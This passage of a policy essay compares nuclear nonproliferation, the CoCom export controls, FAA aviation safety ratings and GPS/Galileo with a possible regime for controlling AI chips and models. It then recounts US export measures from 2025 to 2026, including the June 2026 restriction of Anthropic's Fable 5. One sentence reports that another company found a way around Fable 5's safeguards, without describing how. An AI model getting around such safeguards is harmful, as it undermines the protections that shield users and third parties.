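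The same law therefore produced quick concessions from Taiwan and 17 years of delay from Euratom. Euratom had better access to substitutes, but Washington also trusted the Europeans more and had more to lose from a quarrel with its main allies than from one with Taiwan. An AI safety regime would probably still be enforced unequally. The European Union could refuse an American rule for years and keep its supply of chips, while a small state that refused the same rule might lose its supply within months, and it would notice the unequal treatment.

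Pakistan had less to bargain with than Europe, but it wanted the bomb far more, because it had lost a war to India in 1971 and India had then tested a nuclear device. It ordered a reprocessing plant from France, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another route to the bomb, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the enrichment industry, had brought home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistani agents bought the parts separately from European firms. Export controls covered whole centrifuges more thoroughly than the valves, pumps and special steel that went into them, and many of the firms either did not know what they were supplying or did not ask.

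The United States cut off economic aid to Pakistan in April 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and by 1981 it was offering $3.2 billion in new aid. Cleary gives two main reasons for America's mixed record in stopping countries from making nuclear fuel. Competing interests like this one get in the way, and governments respond more to their basic circumstances, such as a hostile neighbour, than to diplomacy. Pakistan, which tested its weapons in 1998, also fits Miller's argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions mostly fall on the governments least likely to yield.

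### Unequal duties

Many governments have objected to the division between five states that may keep nuclear weapons and everyone else, but in the 1970s the sharper complaint was about access to technology. Habib and Lord noted that Iranian, Korean and Brazilian officials resented being refused equipment that they were willing to put under inspection. South Korea and Iran had also joined the NPT, which many people had expected to make access easier. South Korea's acting foreign minister asked why Washington objected to a Korean reprocessing plant when it had accepted a Japanese one. He had a point, since Japan had not yet ratified the treaty. Washington objected because President Park had ordered the development of a bomb, but American officials could not say so publicly without revealing their intelligence. An AI provider would face the same difficulty if it refused chips to a country on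 secret evidence.

The slow pace of disarmament has caused more lasting anger. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, but all five recognised powers are modernising their weapons and China is adding to its stockpile. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test again, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Supporters of the exemption could say it brought more reactors under inspection. But other countries had given up the bomb to qualify for the same trade, and Pakistan, which wanted similar treatment, did not get it. India had a large market to offer and was useful to Washington as a counterweight to China.

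In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It came into force in 2021 and now has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. These governments have generally stayed in the NPT and continued to accept inspections. Their protest is therefore evidence that they believe strongly in the rule against nuclear weapons but think poorly of the states that enforce it on others. States can object to unequal duties without defecting, and the loudest critics may be among the most reliable members.

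Defenders of the NPT reply that most states stay because the treaty restrains their neighbours. A country that gives up the bomb gains a lot if its rivals give it up too and inspectors check that they have. Some evidence supports this. Members agreed in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. American officials feared in 1975 that a South Korean reprocessing plant would make Japan less likely to ratify, and Japan did ratify a few months after South Korea cancelled the plant. When the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, it reserved the right to renegotiate if another country in the Middle East got better terms.

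The reply explains less about countries that never wanted a bomb or that the United States protects, since they give up little by joining. The argument is also weaker for AI. If Kenya keeps records of who rents its chips, it mostly protects people in other countries, and Kenya itself is protected only if dozens of distant countries do the same. A regional agreement to contain AI agents in shared banking or power networks would be closer to the nuclear case, because each government could see what it gained from its neighbours.

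### Where the comparison with AI holds

Belfield argues that advanced AI is in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 makers, while Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. This holds for chips and the machines that make them, but much less well for models, which many firms in several countries now supply.

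| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few dozen states at most | Very few for chips, many for models | For chips only |
| What inspectors can count | Fuel, plutonium and centrifuges | Chips and large data centres, but not copies of a model | In part |
| Need for resupply | Fresh fuel every year or two | None for delivered chips; constant for hosted models | In part |
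| Steps from civilian to harmful use | Reprocessing or enrichment, then weapon-building | Often only a different request to the same model | No |
| Time for the technology to spread | Years or decades | Months for many abilities | No |

Critics of the comparison object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of its training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity that governments can monitor. His reply is sound for the few countries where companies train frontier models, but most dependent states only run models, so the danger there comes from the finished product. An inspector can detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium by checking the accounts, but a thief could copy Kimi K3 onto a portable drive and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

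Pakistan's programme is the closest nuclear equivalent to the theft of an AI model, because it also began with copied information. But the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan copied were useless without thousands of precisely made parts, and Pakistan needed years to buy the parts and make them work. Someone with a copied model needs only enough chips to run it, and can rent them. An AI regime would therefore have to rely mostly on controls on chips and data centres, whereas the nuclear regime relied on controls on both designs and parts.

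In one way, AI providers have more to offer than nuclear suppliers. American governments repeatedly proposed to guarantee other countries' fuel supplies if they did not make their own, but Cleary explains that few were interested because they could already buy plenty of fuel on the open market. Advanced chips are scarce, so a guaranteed supply of them would be worth much more.

Hosted AI models also resemble an arrangement the United States offered Iran in 1976. Iran would buy American reactor fuel, and the United States could buy back the used fuel with the plutonium still in it. Iran would have had the electricity without the plutonium, much as a ministry using a hosted model gets answers without holding the weights. The Shah's negotiators turned the offer down, even though the draft accepted in principle that Iran might one day reprocess the fuel itself. They had alternatives in France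 and West Germany. Cleary also quotes an American ambassador's report that Iranians resented an earlier plan for a shared regional plant as a means of international control. Governments may object to hosted models for the same reason, however safe the arrangement is.

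## Past regimes for technology exports, aviation and satellite navigation

Western governments tried to keep computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which started in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had seventeen. Nuclear suppliers had to watch a few hundred reactors and a small number of fuel plants, but thousands of firms made or resold the goods CoCom controlled, and most buyers wanted them for ordinary business. This made CoCom's problem more like that of AI chip controls.

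### CoCom's informal rules

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how CoCom worked without a treaty or any power to punish. Members agreed unanimously on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each government applied the lists through its own export law. A government that wanted to sell a listed item asked for an exception, which any other member could block.

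The United States had enormous leverage at first. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of all trade between Western and Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. It never carried out the threat, partly because it could avoid punishing an ally by approving the sale as an exception.

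The allies stayed in CoCom for almost forty years after that. West German and French officials told the study's researchers that they supported withholding military technology, so part of their compliance probably came from a shared belief in the rule. But the rule had also become easier to keep, as the embargo list shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976. One French official remarked that "when the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter".

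Most quarrels were about lost trade. In 1977 the members rejected 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American exporters had made 419 of the 1,087 requests. Europeans suspected the United States of delaying their sales to help American competitors, while American executives thought European governments let their own firms cheat. In the 1980s an expert panel looked for evidence that the United States used exceptions for commercial advantage and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel also criticised the rule that all members had to agree before an item came off the list. One government could preserve a control that the others thought pointless, and the others might then enforce it laxly.

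The United States caused more resentment by requiring foreign firms to get its permission before reselling American goods or products containing American parts. Many firms ignored the requirement, especially when the American parts were minor, and others removed the parts. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* recounts visits to six European countries in 1986, where company after company described its efforts to design around American components. One British firm was using a computer to list the American components it needed to replace. The panel thought American suppliers would find it very hard to win such customers back.

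### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the best-known violation of CoCom's rules, a Soviet trade agency bought machines to cut quieter submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the agency four milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four more for $10.7 million in 1983. CoCom barred the sale of machines that could cut along three or more axes at once. The first four had nine axes, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a permitted model with two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and declared that the computers were for a simpler model. According to The Christian Science Monitor, lawyers who investigated the sales concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised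 them.

The Japanese government was slow to accept the evidence. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst, Japan rejected American intelligence twice in 1986, the second time using information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987, and Japan admitted the violation that summer. A government might make the same mistake if it were asked whether one of its data centres had rented chips to a forbidden customer, since it would probably ask the data centre first.

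Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the firm an estimated $100 million or more in sales. The propeller machines had brought in $28 million. Judged by sales alone, the deals were worth making if the firm thought its chance of being caught and punished this way was below 28 per cent. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so even the lowest is about 35 times what the Soviet Union paid for the machines.

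Many members of the US Congress wanted a harsher penalty. The Reagan administration argued that sanctions would look like an attack on Japan, and that working with allies to improve CoCom would be better. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in August 1988. It barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years, and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies. By then Japan and Norway had tightened their export laws.

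### Neutral countries that followed the rules

Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral, but they could have made it useless by selling the communist bloc what its members would not. The United States withheld essential goods from Sweden and Switzerland until both agreed in 1951 to limit their trade with the bloc (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019, *No room for neutrality?*). Neither government signed a formal treaty. Sweden told its companies to refuse orders for listed goods and to blame a shortage of capacity or raw materials.

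These countries lost influence by staying outside. Denmark, as a member, could join other small states in blocking American proposals, whereas each neutral country negotiated alone and had to keep proving it could be trusted. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. But the neutral countries also gained some trade. During the Korean War they supplied about half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to socialist Europe, and at the end of the 1950s still nearly 40 per cent.

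American pressure returned after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, reports that Austria was warned in 1984 that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it controlled re-exports. That December, Austria passed a law applying the exporting country's restrictions to each imported item. Switzerland and Sweden issued similar rules over the next fourteen months. Sweden was already inspecting the buyers of sensitive American computers before delivery and every year afterwards.

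The United States also offered a reward. A 1985 law let it treat countries with controls comparable to CoCom's as members, so their firms could get American technology quickly and without a separate licence for each purchase. This was known as "Gold Card" status. The offer set the neutral countries against one another, because once one qualified, firms in the others were at a disadvantage. The United States pressed Finland too. In 1984 it held up a sale of night sights to the Finnish army, although American officials repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial leaks had occurred through their country.

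The neutral countries complied partly because they feared losing American supplies, but Jensen-Eriksen points out that many of their officials and industrialists also disliked communism and wanted closer ties with the West. The National Academies found that these countries' agreements covered goods from CoCom members but mostly did not restrict the countries' own products. A country that buys AI chips might similarly agree to stop the resale of Nvidia chips but refuse any limit on what its own firms sell.

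CoCom's members and most of its neutral partners agreed that the Soviet military should not have the best Western technology, but few of them accepted American authority over their own firms' resales. Free-riding through lax enforcement and extra sales by neutral countries was common. Defection was mostly secret and mostly by companies. Governments openly overrode a CoCom refusal only about a dozen times in its first thirty years. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI safety regime would lack such a common enemy from the start, so its members would need some other reason to accept the lost trade.

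### The American aviation safety rating

The United States also judges other countries' aviation regulators, and it has met much less resistance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards. The treaty that created it requires members to recognise one another's licences and certificates, provided the rules behind them meet those standards. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to check whether foreign governments were applying the standards. The FAA assesses each country's regulator, not individual airlines.

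FAA inspectors assess countries using a standard checklist. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (FAA, 2013) groups its items under eight headings, such as aviation law, operating regulations and the organisation of the regulator. The FAA publishes the result as Category 1 if the country meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when Costa Rica dropped to Category 2 in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The rating applies to airlines that use their own aircraft and crews, so an airline from a Category 2 country can still expand by hiring both from a Category 1 country.

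The FAA downgraded India from Category 1 in January 2014. ICAO auditors had raised concerns about India's regulator in 2012, and an FAA team had found too few trained inspectors in 2013. India's aviation minister called the downgrade surprising and disappointing, but he promised to fix the problems and did not dispute the standard. The government created 75 posts for flight inspectors, and the FAA reinspected and restored the rating in April 2015, after 14 months. Air India opened a route to San Francisco that December.

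Thailand took more than nine years to regain the FAA's Category 1 rating. ICAO found in early 2015 that the Thai regulator was certifying airlines without proper checks, and Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand that December. Thailand set up a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines and in 2017 barred those that had not yet passed from flying abroad. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025.

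The difference is probably due in part to what each country stood to lose. Indian airlines wanted more American routes, while Thai Airways had closed its last American route shortly before the downgrade. Thailand responded much faster to the ICAO warning than to the downgrade, because the warning meant it was losing flights to nearby countries that send it millions of tourists. But Thailand's faults were also more serious than India's, and the pandemic delayed inspections, so the comparison is only suggestive.

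Several features make the FAA's judgement easier to accept, although it acts alone. ICAO's members, including India and Thailand, adopted the standards themselves, so a minister can present the repairs as keeping an international promise rather than obeying Washington. ICAO's auditors had also found fault with both countries before the FAA did. The penalty is too narrow to threaten a country with ruin, and it applies to the activity that the fault makes dangerous. A regulator can also learn from the checklist what it must do to recover. Malaysia, Mexico and Costa Rica all lost Category 1 between 2019 and 2021 and had regained it by April 2025, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

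An obvious complaint about the FAA's ratings is that nobody rates the FAA with comparable consequences. The FAA had approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own checks before letting it fly again. The FAA still downgraded Malaysia's safety rating eight months after the grounding (FAA, 2019), and Malaysia fixed the problems. Malaysia may have believed in the ICAO standard regardless of what it thought of the FAA, or it may have wanted access to American airports.

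The rating has therefore had fairly high legitimacy for one government's decision about another. Free-riding is limited, because a country that inspects its airlines protects its own passengers first. No country has left ICAO over a downgrade, but some tolerate the lower rating, and Bangladesh was still in Category 2 in April 2025. In the earlier compliance formula, b is the safety a state gains for itself by complying. It is large for aviation and much smaller for keeping records of who rents AI chips, so the same kind of rating would probably achieve less there.

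### GPS and Galileo

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which has no safety standard for its users to break. Anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal free. But until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded that signal, which could put a position off by about 100 metres, and it could also deny the signal to a whole region. It had never singled out its European allies for either.

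The European Union still began planning its own system, Galileo, in 1999. President Clinton ended the blurring of civilian GPS signals in 2000, but the United States kept the ability to bring it back, and the EU continued planning. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO's defence ministers to object that Galileo could complicate military operations. The same month, the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States without Galileo. His objection is close to the republican idea of domination, since it concerned what Washington could do rather than anything it had done to France. The EU approved the development of Galileo in March 2002.

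Europe's planners expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying much of it, and to start service in 2008. Talks with the investors collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the whole cost. It budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for 2014 to 2020, which also covered EGNOS, a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, nearly fifteen years after its approval.

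Europe and the United States settled their dispute long before that. In 2004 Europe agreed to arrange its signals so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming their own military signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. In 2007 the United States announced that its next satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal. This commitment was harder to reverse than a presidential order because it was built into the hardware, but it came five years after Europe had committed itself to Galileo. Even in 2001 it might not have changed Europe's decision, because Europe also wanted the jobs and the technology.

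Galileo made it possible for Europe to stop using GPS, but few users did. Most new phones use both systems, and when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers kept working with GPS. Europe had therefore hedged against losing GPS rather than defecting from it. It had also stopped free-riding on GPS, because Galileo's signals are free to everyone and make positioning more reliable for American users too. The United States lost some power over its allies, but they still trusted it enough that none left NATO.

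A shared alternative can create a new dependence. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the remaining members shut it out of Galileo's encrypted service for governments, which British firms had helped to build. Britain considered building its own system for £3 billion to £5 billion, but gave up the idea in 2020. Smaller countries that pool their money for a joint AI model or data centre could also lose access if they later fell out with their partners.

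### How the penalties compare

| | CoCom | Aviation rating | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard | The members; neutral countries had no vote | ICAO's members, including the countries rated | Nobody; the United States decided alone |
| How predictable the penalty was | Low, with delays and refusals case by case | High, with a freeze on new flights | Low, at the choice of the US government |
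| How a country could recover | By copying CoCom's controls | By correcting listed faults and passing a new assessment | No procedure |
| Time to build a substitute | Months or years, depending on the part | No substitute for American airports | Nearly 15 years |

The cases do not prove that a predictable penalty keeps countries from leaving, because the countries also had different alternatives. India could not replace the American market, no matter how unfairly the FAA treated it, whereas European firms could buy Japanese components and Europe could launch its own satellites. The cases show more clearly that customers prepare to leave before anyone has cut them off. The EU spent about fifteen years and more than €10 billion to protect itself against losing GPS, which had never happened to it. A government that wants protection against losing an American AI model can download an open-weight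 one, so a model provider has far less time to earn its customers' trust than the United States had with GPS.

An AI regime could copy the aviation penalty by letting a country that failed an inspection keep its chips but buy no more until it had corrected the faults. The regime would first need a standard that the inspected countries had helped to write. The certification plan of Trager and colleagues uses ICAO as one of its models. But a freeze would be much harsher for AI than for aviation. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a freeze as long as India's would leave a country with roughly a third of its original share, and one as long as Thailand's would leave it with almost nothing. Inspectors would have to return within weeks of the country correcting the faults, or the regime would have to let it keep buying a smaller number of chips until they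 did.

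## The conditions the United States has set on its chips and models since 2025

The United States once offered other countries terms for buying AI chips that worked somewhat like the aviation rating, with a published limit on purchases and a published way to raise it. The Biden administration issued these terms, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. American firms could sell unlimited chips to 18 close allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, and almost none to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The middle tier held everyone else, including Kenya, India, the United Arab Emirates and some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

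The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the terms for the middle tier. Ordinary buyers in each country could together import up to 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double this cap by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States. A company that met American security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside its country's cap. The standards covered the company's ownership, staff, suppliers and protection of data, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

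The Framework also controlled models for the first time. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The controls did not cover open-weight models or stop foreigners from using American models over the internet.

The chip caps would have had little effect on most governments. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips, enough to hold 94 copies of Kimi K3, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The caps mattered to countries that wanted to host very large data centres, such as India and the Emirates. The White House said it had consulted foreign allies for ten months, but they had no vote. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in the middle tier were among the critics. Poland could reasonably ask why it was considered a less trustworthy place for chips than Germany, which belongs to the same alliance and single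 market.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Framework. At that point it only stopped enforcing the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not formally remove most of the text, including the control on weights, until November 2026. Because enforcement stopped, nobody learned how many governments would have tightened their own export controls in return for another 50,000 chips. That would have been the best evidence yet on whether dependence on chips leads to compliance.

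### Separate bargains

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time, and its best-known deal is with the United Arab Emirates. Part of that deal predates Trump's return to office. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese firms. Under pressure from American officials, it agreed in 2023 to phase out the equipment, and it soon sold the shares. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

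In May 2025, while Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus there that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. According to press reports, the preliminary terms allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and most of the rest for American companies operating in the country. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements.

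G42's break with Huawei is one of the clearest cases of a company in a dependent state changing its conduct to get American AI. Replacing equipment costs money and is hard to reverse, so G42 did more than promise to comply. It also acted before most of the chips arrived, when a refusal would have hurt most. But its main concession was giving up a Chinese supplier. The assurances about security and responsible use are closer to a safety standard, though outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies keep them. The Emirates could also offer billions of dollars of investment in return for chips, which Kenya could not. Without published terms, Kenya would have to negotiate just to find out what Washington wanted.

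In July 2025, Trump added the American AI Exports Program, under which companies offer foreign buyers chips, models and software as a package. The companies selected get faster reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Framework, but one that only promotes exports. A country that buys the package is more likely to run American models, rather than Chinese ones, on its American chips. This makes it more dependent on the United States, which does not ask it to use AI more safely.

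In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a more powerful version of the H100, even to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

### The June 2026 order

Until June 2026 the United States had never used export controls to stop people from using a running AI model. At the start of that month it seemed to be moving towards voluntary cooperation with developers. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

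On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Another company then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government says Anthropic refused.

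On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

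Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models kept running. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the restrictions had to remain until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

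Lutnick partly relented in a letter on 26 June. He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, all of them American. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

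Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign organisations could have Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company had promised in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to some new models and computing power for testing them.

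These were all promises by the developer. A Kenyan hospital with perfect security would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June like everyone else, and nothing it did could have brought the model back sooner. The shutdown is therefore evidence about r in the earlier compliance formula (the chance of losing access despite complying), but not about q (the chance that the provider catches and punishes a breach).

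### The dispute over the law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which under American export law lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

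Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will obtain an item.

Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. When someone in Nairobi queries a model in Virginia, they receive an answer, but the weights stay in Virginia. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the Commerce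 Department did not clearly have that power already.

The department could answer that access to a model lets people copy its abilities. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough to make access an export. The rule that treats giving source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

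Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled information. The government could then order Anthropic to block those answers, but it could justify cutting off the whole model only if the company's filters were not good enough. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

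The order's breadth is harder to defend. The regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, even a Canadian working at Anthropic's offices. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its case.

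Foreign governments have an interest in whether American courts treat remote access as an export, although none of them was a party to the case. If the courts held that it is not, the executive branch would lose its quickest means of cutting off a hosted model, at least until Congress changed the law. Customers would then have some protection that did not depend on a president's goodwill.

### A lever against dependants or a clumsy safety measure

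European politicians described the order as a kill switch. Woodward and Rogoyski also treat it as a provider state closing a chokepoint, and they stress that Washington published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. As an example of the damage, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days. The people cut off included network defenders in allied countries, who could have used the model to find weaknesses before attackers did.

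Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also criticises the secrecy and the lack of consultation, but doubts that Washington meant to single out foreigners, and sees the order as a safety measure issued under a law poorly suited to it. In this account, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, Americans included. When the company refused, they had no quick legal way to force it. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes mostly from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no American agency can recall an AI model as the government can recall a medicine. Export law was available immediately, but it restricts only what foreigners receive.

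Christakis has the more convincing account of 12 June, because a government that wanted to keep the models for Americans is unlikely to have started by asking the company to withdraw them from Americans too. The exemption of 26 June fits his account less well. By then officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and they chose only American organisations. Those organisations' foreign employees could use it, so access now depended on the employer's home country instead of the user's nationality. A London bank still had no access to a tool that its competitor in New York might have.

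Some observers suspected that a grudge lay behind the government's order to Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over this in court. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests a broader policy, although Anthropic was given an order rather than a request.

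Under any of these explanations, the order had little procedural legitimacy, because the people it affected saw neither the evidence nor the standard. It might still have gained some legitimacy if it had prevented an attack. But Anthropic reports that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same software faults, so the government would struggle to show that the shutdown made anyone safer.

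The explanations differ more in what they imply for reform. If the problem was a missing procedure, Congress can create one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period, an appeals process and a written finding of broad harm. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. Published criteria would at least show foreign customers what might lead to a shutdown. The time limit would not have helped them in June, because Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days. The reforms would mostly protect American developers, and a foreign ministry of health, for example, would still have no right to a hearing. But if Washington values the power to cut off other countries at will, it has little reason to adopt even these limits.

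### Britain's access to unreleased models

The Trump administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the administration had reversed this decision.

Britain pays for AI safety tests whose results help other countries, so it is not free-riding. Anthropic names the institute among those that spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The American request would have made an ally contribute less than it wanted to. It would also have weakened one of the few outside checks on American developers, which other states need most when the danger comes from an American laboratory.

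The administration had made a request rather than an order, but a developer that may need an export licence next month has good reason to comply. The reversal lets companies resume cooperating with Britain but gives the institute no right to see their models, so a later request could stop the tests again.

By then the administration was itself asking more of developers. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement is a full safety standard, and it binds companies in the provider state, where it is most useful.

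### The chip rule of November 2026

The current chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it. BIS did not invite public comment beforehand but is accepting it until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting American chips in third countries.

Under the main control, according to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes the companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures chips by the speed and precision of their calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data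 centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two of them.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. The rule largely avoids the legal problem of the June order because it controls the delivery of chips rather than treating each remote user as the recipient of an export.

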